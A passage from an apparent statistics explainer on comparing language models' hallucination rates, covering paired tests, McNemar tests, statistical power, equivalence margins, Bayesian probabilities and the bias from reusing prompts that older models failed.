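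The predecessor's confidence interval is 17.5% to 22.5% and the successor's is 14.7% to 19.3%, so they overlap. The successor's measured hallucination rate is 3.0 points lower. Treating the samples as independent gives this reduction a standard error of 1.74 points and a confidence interval from −0.4 to 6.4 points. That interval includes zero, so the difference is not significant by the unpaired method.

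For the paired method, give each question a score of 1 if only the predecessor hallucinates, −1 if only the successor does, and 0 if they behave alike. Let b be the number of questions with a score of 1, c the number with a score of −1, and n the number of all questions. The average score is (b − c) / n, which is the reduction in the hallucination rate. The average squared score is (b + c) / n, because both 1 and −1 have a square of 1. The variance of the scores is the average square minus the square of the average:

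(b + c) / n − ( (b − c) / n )².

Dividing the variance by n and taking the square root gives the standard error of the reduction:

√( b + c − (b − c)² / n ) / n.

Here b is 70 and c is 40, so the standard error is √(110 − 0.9) / 1,000, or 1.04 points. The interval runs from about 0.95 to 5.05 points. It excludes zero, so the reduction is significant. To get the same precision with separate sets of questions, the developer would have needed about 2,760 questions for each model.

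In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller recommends this method whenever two models answer the same questions. He describes the gain in precision as "free", because it requires no further answers from either model. He also gives an equivalent formula that uses the correlation r between the two models' scores:

√( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B ).

In the example, r is 0.64. If both rates have the same standard error, a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance of the difference. (Miller reports a reduction of a third in his worked example, apparently because of an arithmetic slip. His formula gives a half.) The method also works for scores other than pass and fail. For the stereotype test, OpenAI could have subtracted one model's score from the other's on each prompt and calculated an interval for the average difference.

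When the models answer the same questions, intervals that don't overlap still indicate a significant difference, because the paired standard error can never be larger than SE_A + SE_B. But the difference can also be significant when one model's rate lies inside the other's interval. If the predecessor makes 200 errors on 1,000 questions, and the successor fixes 30 of them and adds 10 new ones, the successor's rate is 18%, which lies inside the predecessor's interval. The difference is still significant, because the paired interval for the reduction is 0.8 to 3.2 points, which excludes zero.

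Pairing removes the effect of shared difficulty, but it doesn't remove the randomness in each model's answers. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of hallucinating on each of 200 questions and never hallucinates on the others. Two runs of this model would disagree on about 100 questions. These disagreements favour neither run on average, but they widen the interval for the difference.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared every pair of models on a collection of tests, using millions of answers. In paired comparisons, the noise from variation in a model's answers to the same question was typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. A developer can therefore often make a comparison much more precise by having each model answer every question several times and averaging the scores. Each question's average should then count as one observation, because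 treating ten answers to one question as ten questions would make the confidence interval too narrow.

### The exact McNemar test

The exact McNemar test is a paired test for yes-or-no results, based on a method from McNemar's *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions* (1947). It uses only the discordant questions, those on which exactly one model hallucinates. If the models had the same true hallucination rate, each would be equally likely to be the one that hallucinated on a discordant question.

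In the example, 110 questions are discordant, 40 of them because only the successor hallucinates. The test calculates how often 110 fair tosses would produce 40 heads or fewer, then doubles the result to allow for an equally uneven split in the other direction:

p = 2 × [ C(110, 0) + C(110, 1) + … + C(110, 40) ] / 2^110,

where C(110, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 110. The result, called a p-value, is about 0.005. If the models had the same true rate, a split at least this uneven would occur about five times in a thousand.

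The 130 questions on which both models hallucinate and the 760 on which neither does don't affect the p-value, but they do affect the size of the difference. On a test of 10,000 questions, the same 70 and 40 discordant questions would give the same p-value, but the reduction would be only 0.3 percentage points instead of 3. A p-value should therefore be read with the difference and its confidence interval.

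A one-sided version suits a developer who only wants to know whether a model has become worse. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) proposes such a test for comparing a model with an optimized version of it. The test uses the share of discordant questions that the new version got wrong, and the new version is less accurate exactly when the true share is above one half. In the hallucination example, the observed share is 40 out of 110, or 36%, so there is no sign of a decline. The developer has to choose the direction before seeing the results, because choosing it afterwards doubles the chance of a false alarm.

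OpenAI used this test for the disallowed-content results in the GPT-5.5 Instant card, where a "comparable" rating can be based on few discordant prompts. For example, the share of acceptable responses to prompts about extremism fell from 100% with GPT-5.3 Instant to 94.3% with GPT-5.5 Instant, but OpenAI did not mark the fall as significant.

The older model had no failures, so every discordant prompt was one that the newer model failed. Five such prompts give a p-value of 2 × (1/2)^5, or 0.063, and six give 0.031. If OpenAI used a 5% threshold and counted one response per prompt, GPT-5.5 Instant could have failed on at most five prompts. At a failure rate of 5.7%, the set would then contain at most 88 prompts. The next section, on power, covers how large a decline such a small set could miss.

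The exact test is also conservative by design. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated its false-alarm rate in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The rate averaged 2.0% at a nominal level of 5%. They recommend the mid-p test, a variant that subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided p-value. Its false-alarm rate averaged 3.5% and did not exceed 5% in any scenario.

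The choice between the exact and mid-p tests can change the conclusion. In a cancer study that Fagerland and colleagues reanalysed, 22 of 161 patients had different results before and after treatment, 16 in one direction and 6 in the other. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.053 and the mid-p test gives 0.035. With the same counts in a hallucination test, a developer could call two models comparable using the exact test and significantly different using the mid-p test. In the example with 70 and 40 discordant questions, the mid-p value is about 0.004, so both tests lead to the same conclusion.

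The McNemar test suits response-level rates and false answers as a share of all questions, since each model has one yes-or-no result per question. It needs some adjustment for false answers as a share of attempted questions, because the models may attempt different questions. It doesn't suit claim-level rates, because two models that write about the same person will make different claims, and there is usually no way to match one model's claims with the other's.

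### Several claims from one response

Claim-level rates have another problem, because claims from the same response tend to be right or wrong together. Let a response contain m claims, let v be the variance of a single claim's score (1 if false, 0 if true), and let ρ be the correlation between any two claims in the response. If the claims were independent, the variance of their average would be v / m. With the correlation, each of the m × (m − 1) ordered pairs of claims adds ρ × v to the variance of the sum, and the variance of the average becomes

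(v / m) × ( 1 + (m − 1) × ρ ).

With 10 claims per response and a correlation of 0.2, the factor in brackets is 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8, so the true variance is 2.8 times the naive value and the standard error is about 1.67 times as large. 10,000 such claims give about as much precision as 3,600 independent ones. With a correlation of 1, the ten claims in a response would count as a single observation.

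Ignoring this can make a difference look significant when it isn't. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each model writes 500 responses of 10 claims and that the claim-level rate falls from 5% to 4%. Treating all 5,000 claims per model as independent gives an interval of 0.2 to 1.8 points for the reduction. If we multiply the standard error by 1.67, the interval becomes −0.4 to 2.4. Treating claims as independent therefore makes the interval too narrow, whereas using the unpaired formula for questions usually makes it too wide.

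Miller's measurements suggest that a correlation of 0.2 is not extreme. On MGSM, a school mathematics test in which each problem appears in several languages, treating the versions of each problem as a group made the standard error 1.88 times as large. With ten versions per problem, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. On RACE-H, a reading test, accounting for groups of related questions made the standard error 1.10 times as large, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.1 if the groups are of equal size. These correlations are between related questions, not between claims within a response, where the correlation could be higher or lower.

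Miller recommends clustered standard errors for such data, which are calculated from whole groups. To compare two models, he combines this method with pairing. If both models answer the same prompts, an analyst can find the share of false claims in each response, subtract one model's share from the other's for each prompt, and calculate the standard error from these differences. Each prompt then counts once, however many claims the responses contain, and the difficulty that the prompt poses for both models cancels out.

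This gives the average of the rates in individual responses. For a rate that pools all claims, an analyst can use a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the prompts with replacement and recalculates the difference between the models. Each time it draws a prompt, it has to include all of both models' claims in response to that prompt.

### What two published rates leave out

When a system card gives only two rates and the number of shared questions, a reader can calculate the unpaired interval but not the paired one. The paired interval also requires the sum of the two discordant counts, and the rates determine only their difference. All four rows below are consistent with rates of 20% and 17% on 1,000 questions.

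| Both hallucinate | Only predecessor | Only successor | 95% interval for the reduction, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 170 | 30 | 0 | 1.94 to 4.06 |
| 130 | 70 | 40 | 0.95 to 5.05 |
| 34 | 166 | 136 | −0.40 to 6.40 |
| 0 | 200 | 170 | −0.77 to 6.77 |

In the top row, the successor fixes 30 errors and introduces none. In the row with 34 shared errors, the models' errors are unrelated, so the paired interval equals the unpaired one. In the bottom row, the models never hallucinate on the same question, which is implausible for a model and its replacement. The reduction is significant if the models share at least 68 errors, twice the number expected if their errors were unrelated. That much overlap seems likely for two models from one developer, but the published rates aren't enough to confirm it.

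A reader can't judge the precision of the rates if the card gives neither the number of questions nor intervals. If it gives intervals but not the number of questions, the reader can still recover the standard errors from the intervals' widths, provided the developer used the usual formula. For claim-level rates, the number of claims isn't enough to judge the precision, because the reader doesn't know how strongly claims within a response are correlated.

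*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalyses published results for nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. MMLU measures accuracy rather than hallucination, but the same statistics apply. Again, only the overall accuracies were public, so the reanalysis had to use an unpaired test. After correction for the 36 possible pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant: 0.8 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, 1.0 between Llama 3 70B and Nemotron-4 340B, and 1.3 between GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B.

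The 95% intervals also overlap for these three pairs and for no other neighbours, but this match doesn't show that the overlap method works. Each of the three gaps is significant when tested alone with the simple unpaired formula. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's interval is 89.4% to 90.4% and GPT-4o's is 88.6% to 89.6%, but the interval for the difference is about 0.1 to 1.5 points, which excludes zero. The gaps lose significance only after the correction for many comparisons, which a reader interested in only one planned pair wouldn't need.

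Chandrahas describes three as an upper bound because models tend to get the same questions wrong, which would make a paired test more sensitive. He also notes that the published table doesn't show whether all nine models were tested under the same procedure. Calculations from the accuracies couldn't correct for a difference in procedure.

Miller asks developers to publish the difference between two models with its paired standard error and confidence interval, the correlation between the models' scores, the number of questions and, where questions come in groups, the number of groups. For a yes-or-no measure of hallucination, the rest of the paired comparison can be calculated from the number of questions and the two discordant counts, which are the numbers of questions on which only the old model or only the new one hallucinated.

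*IRC-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can identify entities from clues in first-person reminiscences, reports discordant counts that let readers calculate a paired interval. GPT-4o scored 35.06% without worked examples in the prompt and 41.11% with a few. It answered 120 items correctly only without the examples and 400 only with them. The net gain of 280 items implies a test of about 4,630 items, which gives a paired interval of 5.1 to 7.0 points for the improvement.

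The discordant counts can also reveal inconsistencies that can't be seen from the accuracies alone. For a smaller model, the accuracies in the same table rise by 3.56 points, or about 165 items on a test of that size, but the discordant counts of 150 and 275 imply a gain of only 125 items. Either that comparison used fewer items or one of the figures is wrong.

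## If no difference was detected, how large a difference could remain?

When a test detects no difference between two models' hallucination rates, the true difference could still be any value inside the confidence interval. On a test of 1,000 questions, that interval can include both reductions and increases large enough to matter to users. Concluding that there is no important difference therefore takes more evidence than reporting that the test detected no difference.

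Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, warned doctors against treating a failure to find a difference as proof that there is none. One of their examples is a trial that compared the drug octreotide with sclerotherapy, an injection treatment, in 100 patients with bleeding veins. A calculation in the trial's own report called for 1,800 patients. With only 100, the trial had a 5% chance of a significant result if the treatments differed by the amount the researchers considered worthwhile, which is no higher than the usual false-positive rate for identical treatments. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

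Such conclusions can do harm. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack found a statistically significant effect, although the trials together showed a 22% reduction in deaths. According to Altman and Bland, the benefit of the main drug, streptokinase, therefore went unrecognized for a long time. Nine years later, in *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (2004), they were still finding the mistake in new papers. One paper had called an operation to prevent ear infections ineffective, although its confidence interval included an 18% absolute reduction in risk.

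### "Comparable" in OpenAI's system cards

In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI uses "comparable" to mean only that a difference was not statistically significant, which can cause the same confusion. The definition covers the falls in the hate score, from 0.904 to 0.827, and the extremism score, from 1.000 to 0.943. These scores are for disallowed content, not hallucination, but a developer could use the word in the same way for hallucination scores.

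The extremism set seems to have been small, with no more than 88 prompts by the previous section's estimate. If that is right and OpenAI gave every model the same prompts, only a set of 53 fits both GPT-5.5 Instant's score of 0.943 and the 0.981 of an older model, GPT-5.2 Instant. GPT-5.5 Instant would then have failed three prompts, GPT-5.2 Instant one, and GPT-5.5 Instant's immediate predecessor none.

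OpenAI's 53-prompt test could easily have missed a serious rise in failures. If the predecessor never failed and GPT-5.5 Instant's true failure rate were the observed 5.7%, the test would produce the six failures needed for significance only about 8% of the time. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the new model's true failure rate would have to be about 15%.

The card doesn't give the size of the hate set, but we can still make a rough calculation. If a fall of 7.7 points is not significant, its 95% interval includes zero, or nearly does. The interval is roughly symmetric around 7.7, so it must also include a fall of about 15 points.

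*GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (OpenAI, 2026), published three months later, uses the same definition. It also reports a statistically significant decline for GPT-5.6 Sol on a simulated self-harm test, but no increase in undesirable responses during online experiments. This is another null result, and the card doesn't give the size of the increase that the experiments could have detected. OpenAI says it will investigate the disparity.

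### A null result in numbers

In an invented example, a predecessor and its successor answer the same 1,000 questions. The predecessor hallucinates on 200 (20%) and the successor on 190 (19%). The predecessor alone hallucinates on 60 questions, and the successor alone on 50.

The successor's measured rate is 1.0 point lower. The paired standard error is √(110 − 0.1) / 1,000, or 1.05 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from −1.05 to 3.05 points. The exact McNemar test gives a p-value of about 0.39. A developer following OpenAI's definition would call these models comparable.

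The interval runs from an increase of about 1 point in the successor's hallucination rate to a decrease of about 3 points, a relative reduction of about 15%. The estimate is a reduction of 1.0 point. A reduction of 2 points, or a tenth of the predecessor's hallucinations, fits the data as well as no reduction, because both are 1 point from the estimate.

### The smallest difference a test can reliably detect

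Power is the probability that a test detects a true difference of a given size. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that the test would detect with a chosen power, usually 80%.

It follows from the standard error. A two-sided test at the 5% level finds a reduction significant if the observed reduction is larger than 1.96 standard errors. If the true reduction is d, observed reductions scatter around d, and 80% of them are larger than d − 0.84 standard errors. For 80% power, that point has to coincide with the threshold:

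d − 0.84 × SE = 1.96 × SE, so d = 2.80 × SE.

In the example, this is 2.80 × 1.05, or about 2.9 points. The test would miss a true reduction of 2.9 points one time in five. If the true reduction were 1 point, the test would detect it only about 16% of the time.

Low power also distorts the results that do reach significance. Here a measured reduction must be at least 2.1 points to be significant. If the true reduction is 1 point, every significant measured reduction will be more than twice as large as the true one.

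To find the number of questions needed, let v be the variance of the paired score on a single question, which is 0.11 in the example. The standard error is √(v / n), so

n = 2.80² × v / d².

Detecting a 1-point difference takes about 8,600 questions, roughly twice as many as SimpleQA has. If each model answered a separate set of questions, each set would need about 24,600. The number of questions needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many.

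The minimum detectable difference also depends on the share of discordant questions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a study of hidden biases in language models, reports minimum detectable differences for the McNemar test, assuming that 20% of pairs are discordant. At that share, the minimum detectable difference with 1,000 questions would be about 4.0 points instead of 2.9.

*Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a study of how stored memories drift between language models, shows how to report a null result together with the smallest effect the study could reliably detect. With 172 items, that effect was three to four times the observed 0.009, and detecting an effect of the observed size would take 10 to 15 times as many items. The paper concludes that the null result is at least as consistent with an effect too small to detect as with no effect.

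Rare hallucinations are even harder to compare. Suppose a successor halves the response-level rate from 1% to 0.5%. For independent samples, v is the sum of p × (1 − p) for the two models, or 0.0149, and the formula shows that about 4,700 independent responses per model are needed. Detecting a drop from 20% to 10% would take only about 200. With 1,000 responses per model, the predecessor would produce about 10 hallucinations on average and the successor 5, and the chance of a significant result would be roughly one in four. As models improve, a test that was once large enough can therefore become too small to detect another improvement of the same proportion.

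### More answers per question, or more questions

Collecting several answers to each question is often cheaper than writing new questions. Miller gives a formula for how much this helps. If each model answers every question K times, the variance of a question's score is

v = ω² + (σ_A² + σ_B²) / K.

Here σ_A² and σ_B² measure the randomness in each model's answers to the same question, and ω² measures how much the true gap between the models varies from question to question. Averaging repeated answers to each question reduces only the error from the randomness in the answers.

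In Miller's example, a test has 198 questions and each model answers at random to a considerable degree. Going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. (These figures carry over the arithmetic slip mentioned in the previous section. Without it, they would be about 12.9 and 6.8.)

Suppose two thirds of the variance in the example comparing 20% with 19% comes from randomness in the answers. Sampling ten answers per question would then lower the minimum detectable difference from 2.9 points to about 1.9. Unlimited answers would lower it only to 1.7, so a developer would still need more questions to detect a 1-point difference.

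Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how much its answers vary, to remove the randomness. On a true-or-false test where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, a temperature of zero makes each question either certain to be answered correctly or certain to be answered wrongly. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and the total variance is no smaller than with one ordinary answer per question. A temperature of zero can also change the average score, and users may be running the model at another setting.

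Adding questions reduces the uncertainty in a score less if the new questions resemble the old ones. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this on GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics test built from templates that each produce many variants of a problem. One model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each.

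A hallucination test has the same weakness if its questions come in groups, such as ten about each of 100 people. If the paired scores within a group had a correlation of 0.2 (an invented figure), the minimum detectable difference in the example would rise from 2.9 points to about 4.9. Qiu's results are for one model at a time, and the correlation could be lower in a paired comparison because some of what a group's questions share affects both models equally.

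Developers can make these estimates before running a test. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, Qiu used the results of 10 earlier systems to predict how much precision a typical new system's score would lose if the tasks came from fewer software projects. The predictions were within 3% of the median for 119 other systems, except when all the tasks came from a single project. A developer who has the predecessor's answers could make a similar forecast for a hallucination test.

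### Small tests and zero counts

The formulas above rely on the normal approximation, which Bowyer and colleagues found works poorly on small tests, both for single rates and for differences between models. They simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions, and on the small ones the standard intervals for a difference, paired or unpaired, contained the true difference less often than they should. For small tests they recommend Bayesian intervals, which combine the data with a stated assumption about which values were plausible beforehand. They decline to say how many questions a test needs before the standard formula is safe.

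A model that produces no hallucinations in a test may still hallucinate at some rate. If its true rate is p, the chance of seeing no hallucinations in n independent responses is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The result is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand: if an event never occurs in n observations, a 95% interval for its rate runs from 0 to 3/n.

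Suppose two models each answer 300 legal questions without a hallucination. Each could still have a true hallucination rate of up to 1%. If one hallucinated once in 1,000 responses and the other once in 10,000, the test would probably still find no hallucinations from either.

The rule of three also applies to discordant questions. If two models behave alike on all 200 questions of a test, up to 1.5% of similar questions could still be discordant, so the models' hallucination rates could differ by up to 1.5 points. The paired formula gives a standard error of zero in this case, which would rule out any difference.

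### Testing for equivalence and non-inferiority

To show that no important difference exists, a developer must choose a margin before the test, which is the largest difference they consider too small to matter. An equivalence test checks whether the true difference lies within the margin in both directions, while a non-inferiority test checks only whether the new model is not worse by the margin or more.

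Suppose the margin is m points. The usual equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. One checks whether the data rule out a reduction of at least m, and the other checks the same for an increase. Both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate, lies entirely between −m and m. The interval is 90% because each test leaves 5% beyond one end. Non-inferiority requires only that the lower end be above −m.

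In the 20% against 19% example, the 90% interval for the reduction runs from −0.7 to 2.7 points.

| Claim about the successor | Requirement | Met? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucinates less | 95% interval entirely above 0 | No |
| Equivalent, margin of 3 points | 90% interval between −3 and 3 | Yes |
| Equivalent, margin of 2 points | 90% interval between −2 and 2 | No |
| Non-inferior, margin of 1 point | 90% interval entirely above −1 | Yes |

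The developer could therefore say that the successor isn't worse by more than 1 point, which is far more informative than calling the models "comparable". The equivalence test with a 2-point margin fails because the successor might be better by more than 2 points, which wouldn't be a problem for users. Non-inferiority is usually more relevant than equivalence for a new release.

The confidence level can change these results. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, recommends the same procedure with a 95% interval. That interval runs from −1.05 to 3.05, which is just too wide to meet either the margin of 3 points or the non-inferiority margin of 1, so a developer should also choose the confidence level in advance.

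Medical researchers routinely use non-inferiority tests. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes the CAP-IT trial, which tested whether a lower dose of a treatment was non-inferior to a higher one, and a shorter course to a longer one, with a margin of 8 points. The paper cites a difference of 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to 3.9. This interval is well inside the margin, so the result demonstrated non-inferiority.

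Two models can also differ significantly and still pass an equivalence test. *NOLLI* (2026) compares how well models solve puzzles in English and in Korean. Four models showed a significant difference between the languages on McNemar tests, but none of the differences was larger than 4.8 points, and all four models passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points. That margin would be very wide for hallucination. A successor could have a hallucination rate of 25%, up from its predecessor's 20%, and still pass if the test were large enough.

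Showing that two models are equivalent takes a lot of data. Suppose the two models in the example had the same true rate and the same share of discordant questions. With 1,000 questions, they would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points only about 21% of the time. They could never pass with a margin of 1 point, because the interval is 3.4 points wide and would have to fit within a range of 2 points. An 80% chance of passing would take about 2,400 questions for a margin of 2 points and 9,400 for a margin of 1. If the successor were actually 1 point better, the same chance of passing with a margin of 2 points would take about 6,800 questions.

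*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) calculates how many test problems are needed to show equivalence for models compressed to make them cheaper to run. In one case, two compressed versions of the same model scored 0.58 points apart on 1,000 mathematics problems but disagreed on 17.7% of them. Singh calculates that showing equivalence within 2 points with 80% power would take 2,730 problems. That seems too low, because showing equivalence requires two one-sided tests to succeed. The formula gives each test an 80% chance of success, but if the true difference is zero, both succeed only 60% of the time. Reaching 80% power in that case would take about 3,780 problems.

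Even if two models hallucinated at exactly the same rate, they could make different mistakes. Singh examined 1,707 published comparisons of compressed models with their originals. Accuracy was identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. A user who relies on a model for one narrow subject could therefore find the new one worse, even if the overall rate stays the same.

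### Who sets the margin, and when

A developer that wants to call two models equivalent has an incentive to choose a wide margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that make automated decisions, uses a margin of 2 points for accuracy but advises a smaller one for anyone for whom a wrong action is much worse than a review. By the same logic, a hospital and the maker of a trivia app might reasonably want different margins for the same model. If the developer publishes the interval, each can apply its own margin.

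Researchers can justify a margin by comparing it with a difference that people already care about. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points, which is less than the smallest gain from moving to a larger model (5.2 points). It reports the same conclusions for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points. This check is useful, but the range is narrow, so a reader who prefers a margin of 2 points can't assume that the conclusions hold. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 points and repeats its tests with margins of 3 and 7.

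A margin in percentage points also has to suit the hallucination rate. One point is a twentieth of a 20% rate, but at a 1% rate it would allow hallucinations to double, so a quarter-point margin might be more sensible. If both models truly had the same 1% rate, a developer would need about 19,600 independent responses from each to have an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority with that smaller margin. Few developers are likely to collect that many expert-checked medical answers.

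The margin has to be chosen before anyone sees the data, because some margin will always give the desired result. Someone who has seen the interval from −0.7 to 2.7 can claim equivalence by choosing a margin of 3 points, or call the question open by choosing 2. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) takes its margins from the data, so it rightly calls them exclusion bounds and doesn't claim equivalence. In the example, the developer could say that the data exclude a change of more than 2.7 points in either direction, and let readers decide whether that is small.

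Stating a margin in advance is still rare, at least for compressed models. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, taken from papers, model cards and vendors' documentation, and none had a numerical margin stated in advance. OpenAI's definition of "comparable" has no margin either.

Small losses can also add up over several releases. If each successor may be up to 1 point worse than its predecessor, the fifth could be 5 points worse than the original even though every release passed its test. The GPT-5.5 Instant card contains a possible example. On prompts about sexual content involving minors, the share of acceptable responses fell with every release, from 92.4% for GPT-5.1 Instant to 90.8%, 84.5% and then 81.0% for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI tested only the last drop, which was not statistically significant. Also comparing each new model with a fixed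 older one would expose such drift.

### The probability that the successor is better

Unlike a confidence interval, a Bayesian analysis can give the probability that the new model hallucinates less, if the reader first specifies a prior. The prior describes how plausible each possible difference was before the test. A flat prior treats all differences as equally plausible.

With a flat prior, the probability that the successor in the example has a lower true rate is about 83%. There is about a 17% probability that its rate is more than 2 points lower, and about a 3% probability that it is more than 1 point higher. An improvement is therefore about five times as likely as a decline, even though the same data gave "no significant difference". A reader who had only the two rates would have to treat the samples as independent, and would get about 71% instead of 83%.

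A different Bayesian calculation, the Bayes factor, measures how much better one hypothesis predicted the data than another. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* applied it to 43 null results from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The evidence for no effect was strong on average but varied widely, and larger samples generally gave stronger evidence. A null result can therefore be evidence of no effect, but a reader has to check how strong that evidence is in each case.

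In the hallucination example, the evidence for exactly no difference is weak. If the alternative is a distribution of differences centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3 points, the data favour no difference by a factor of about 2. The factor is 1.1 with a standard deviation of 1 point and 6 with 10 points. It is higher with 10 points mainly because that alternative makes large differences likely, and the data exclude them.

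When a test is inconclusive, past releases give some reason to use a prior that favours the successor instead of a flat one. All six of OpenAI's comparisons from April to September 2026 reported an improvement. But the record also includes reversals, such as the rise in hallucination from o1 to o3 and the October update of GPT-6 Luna. Some of the improvements were also measured on prompts that older models had already failed, which favours newer models.

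How much the record changes the 83% probability of an improvement depends on how consistent the reader thinks the record is. Suppose a reader expects an average reduction of 5 points, with a standard deviation of 10 because of the reversals (these numbers are invented). The probability then rises only to 84%. A reader who expects a reduction of 2 points with a standard deviation of 1 ends up at 98%, but was already 98% sure before the test. A history of large improvements doesn't help much here either, because the test has already made a large improvement unlikely for this model.

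Bowyer and colleagues use flat priors for a related reason. A more specific prior can give narrower intervals, but it often rests on unreliable information and can look arbitrary. A prior based on a developer's optimism about its own model would convince few outsiders.

Giving a new model the benefit of the doubt is even riskier when deciding whether to release it. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) compares a rule that blocks a new model only if a test detects harm with one that requires proof of non-inferiority, meaning that the new model is not worse by more than a set margin. In its example, the new model's true score is 0.20 lower than the old one's, the margin is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. The first rule releases this worse model about 56% of the time, and the second less than 0.1% of the time. The first rule is also more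 likely to release a worse model when the test has fewer questions. With a quarter as many, the standard error would double and the rule would release the model about 81% of the time.

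## Can a score change when the model's tendency to hallucinate has not?

Yes, the same model's measured hallucination rate can change by several points if someone else chooses the prompts, the grader marks the answers differently or the model runs under different settings.

Confidence intervals don't account for such errors. A 3-point bias is still 3 points on a test of a million questions, so a very large test can make a false difference look certain.

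### Prompts chosen because an older model failed

OpenAI tests for hallucination partly on conversations that users of its earlier models flagged for factual errors. Testing on these conversations can make a newer model look better than it is.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a predecessor hallucinates with probability 0.1 on 90% of prompts and 0.9 on the other 10%, its weak points. Its average hallucination rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. A developer runs it once on each prompt and collects the prompts on which it hallucinated. Half of the hallucinations come from the weak points (0.09 of the 0.18), so these make up half of the collected set, compared with a tenth of all prompts. When the predecessor answers the collected prompts again, it hallucinates on 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 50%, of them.

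A successor with the same 18% average but unrelated weak points would hallucinate on 18% of the collected prompts, because they are no harder for it than any others. The developer would measure a fall from 50% to 18%, a 64% reduction, even though the two models hallucinate equally often on average.

The predecessor's own rate on these prompts also fell, from 100% when the developer collected them to 50% on the second attempt. This is regression to the mean. Results picked for being extreme are usually less extreme when measured again, because they were extreme partly by luck. Counting the original flagged answers as the predecessor's score would exaggerate the improvement even more. OpenAI takes the older models' figures from their latest versions, which suggests that it runs them again. But a rerun doesn't change which prompts are in the set, so the gap between 50% and 18% remains.

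Real models share weak points. A model and its replacement probably learn from much of the same text, and an obscure fact is hard for both. Let r be the correlation, across all prompts, between the two models' probabilities of hallucinating. If the successor has the same mix of easy and hard prompts as the predecessor, its expected rate on the collected set is

18% + r × 32%,

where 32 points is the gap between the predecessor's 50% on the set and its 18% average.

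| Correlation r | Successor's rate on the collected prompts | Apparent reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 18% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 32% |
| 0.8 | 43.6% | 13% |
| 0.95 | 48.4% | 3% |
| 1 | 50% | None |

The bias is small for closely related models, but it matters most when the reported difference is also small. In this example, a correlation of 0.95 would be enough to produce a 3% reduction, which is what OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5's responses. It could perhaps also explain the "slightly fewer factual errors" of GPT-5.6 Sol. A 60% reduction would require the two models' weak points to be almost unrelated, which is implausible for models from one developer. The example shows that the bias is possible, not that OpenAI's reported gains are false.

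The bias also depends on which models the users were talking to, which OpenAI describes only as "prior models". If users flagged responses from a model two generations old, the developer didn't select the prompts for the predecessor's failures, and the bias depends on how closely each of the compared models resembles the older one. If the correlation with the older model were 0.8 for the predecessor and 0.7 for the successor, the rates in the example would be 43.6% and 40.4%, an apparent reduction of 7%.

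OpenAI's other measure on these conversations, how often a model repeats the flagged error, can be more strongly biased. The list contains only errors that older models made, and there is no matching list of errors that only the successor makes. A successor that replaced every old error with a new one would therefore get a perfect score.

OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in another part of the Astra card. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted fewer jailbreaks than Astra on a fixed set of prompts, and OpenAI calls this "expected" because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. In the hallucination section, OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use, but it doesn't warn that the selection of prompts could affect the comparison between models.

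OpenAI has good reasons to use these flagged conversations, since they show where factual errors harmed real users' experience and hard prompts give what OpenAI calls "a sensitive research signal over time". But they are better suited to checking whether OpenAI fixed what users complained about than to measuring hallucination in general.

Public tests can have the same bias. When several SimpleQA questions had the same source, Haas and colleagues preferred to keep one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. They used the same three models to pick hard questions at later steps. SimpleQA Verified is therefore harder for those models than for others of equal ability, so comparing any of them with its successor favours the successor. This bias has less effect on a comparison between two newer models.

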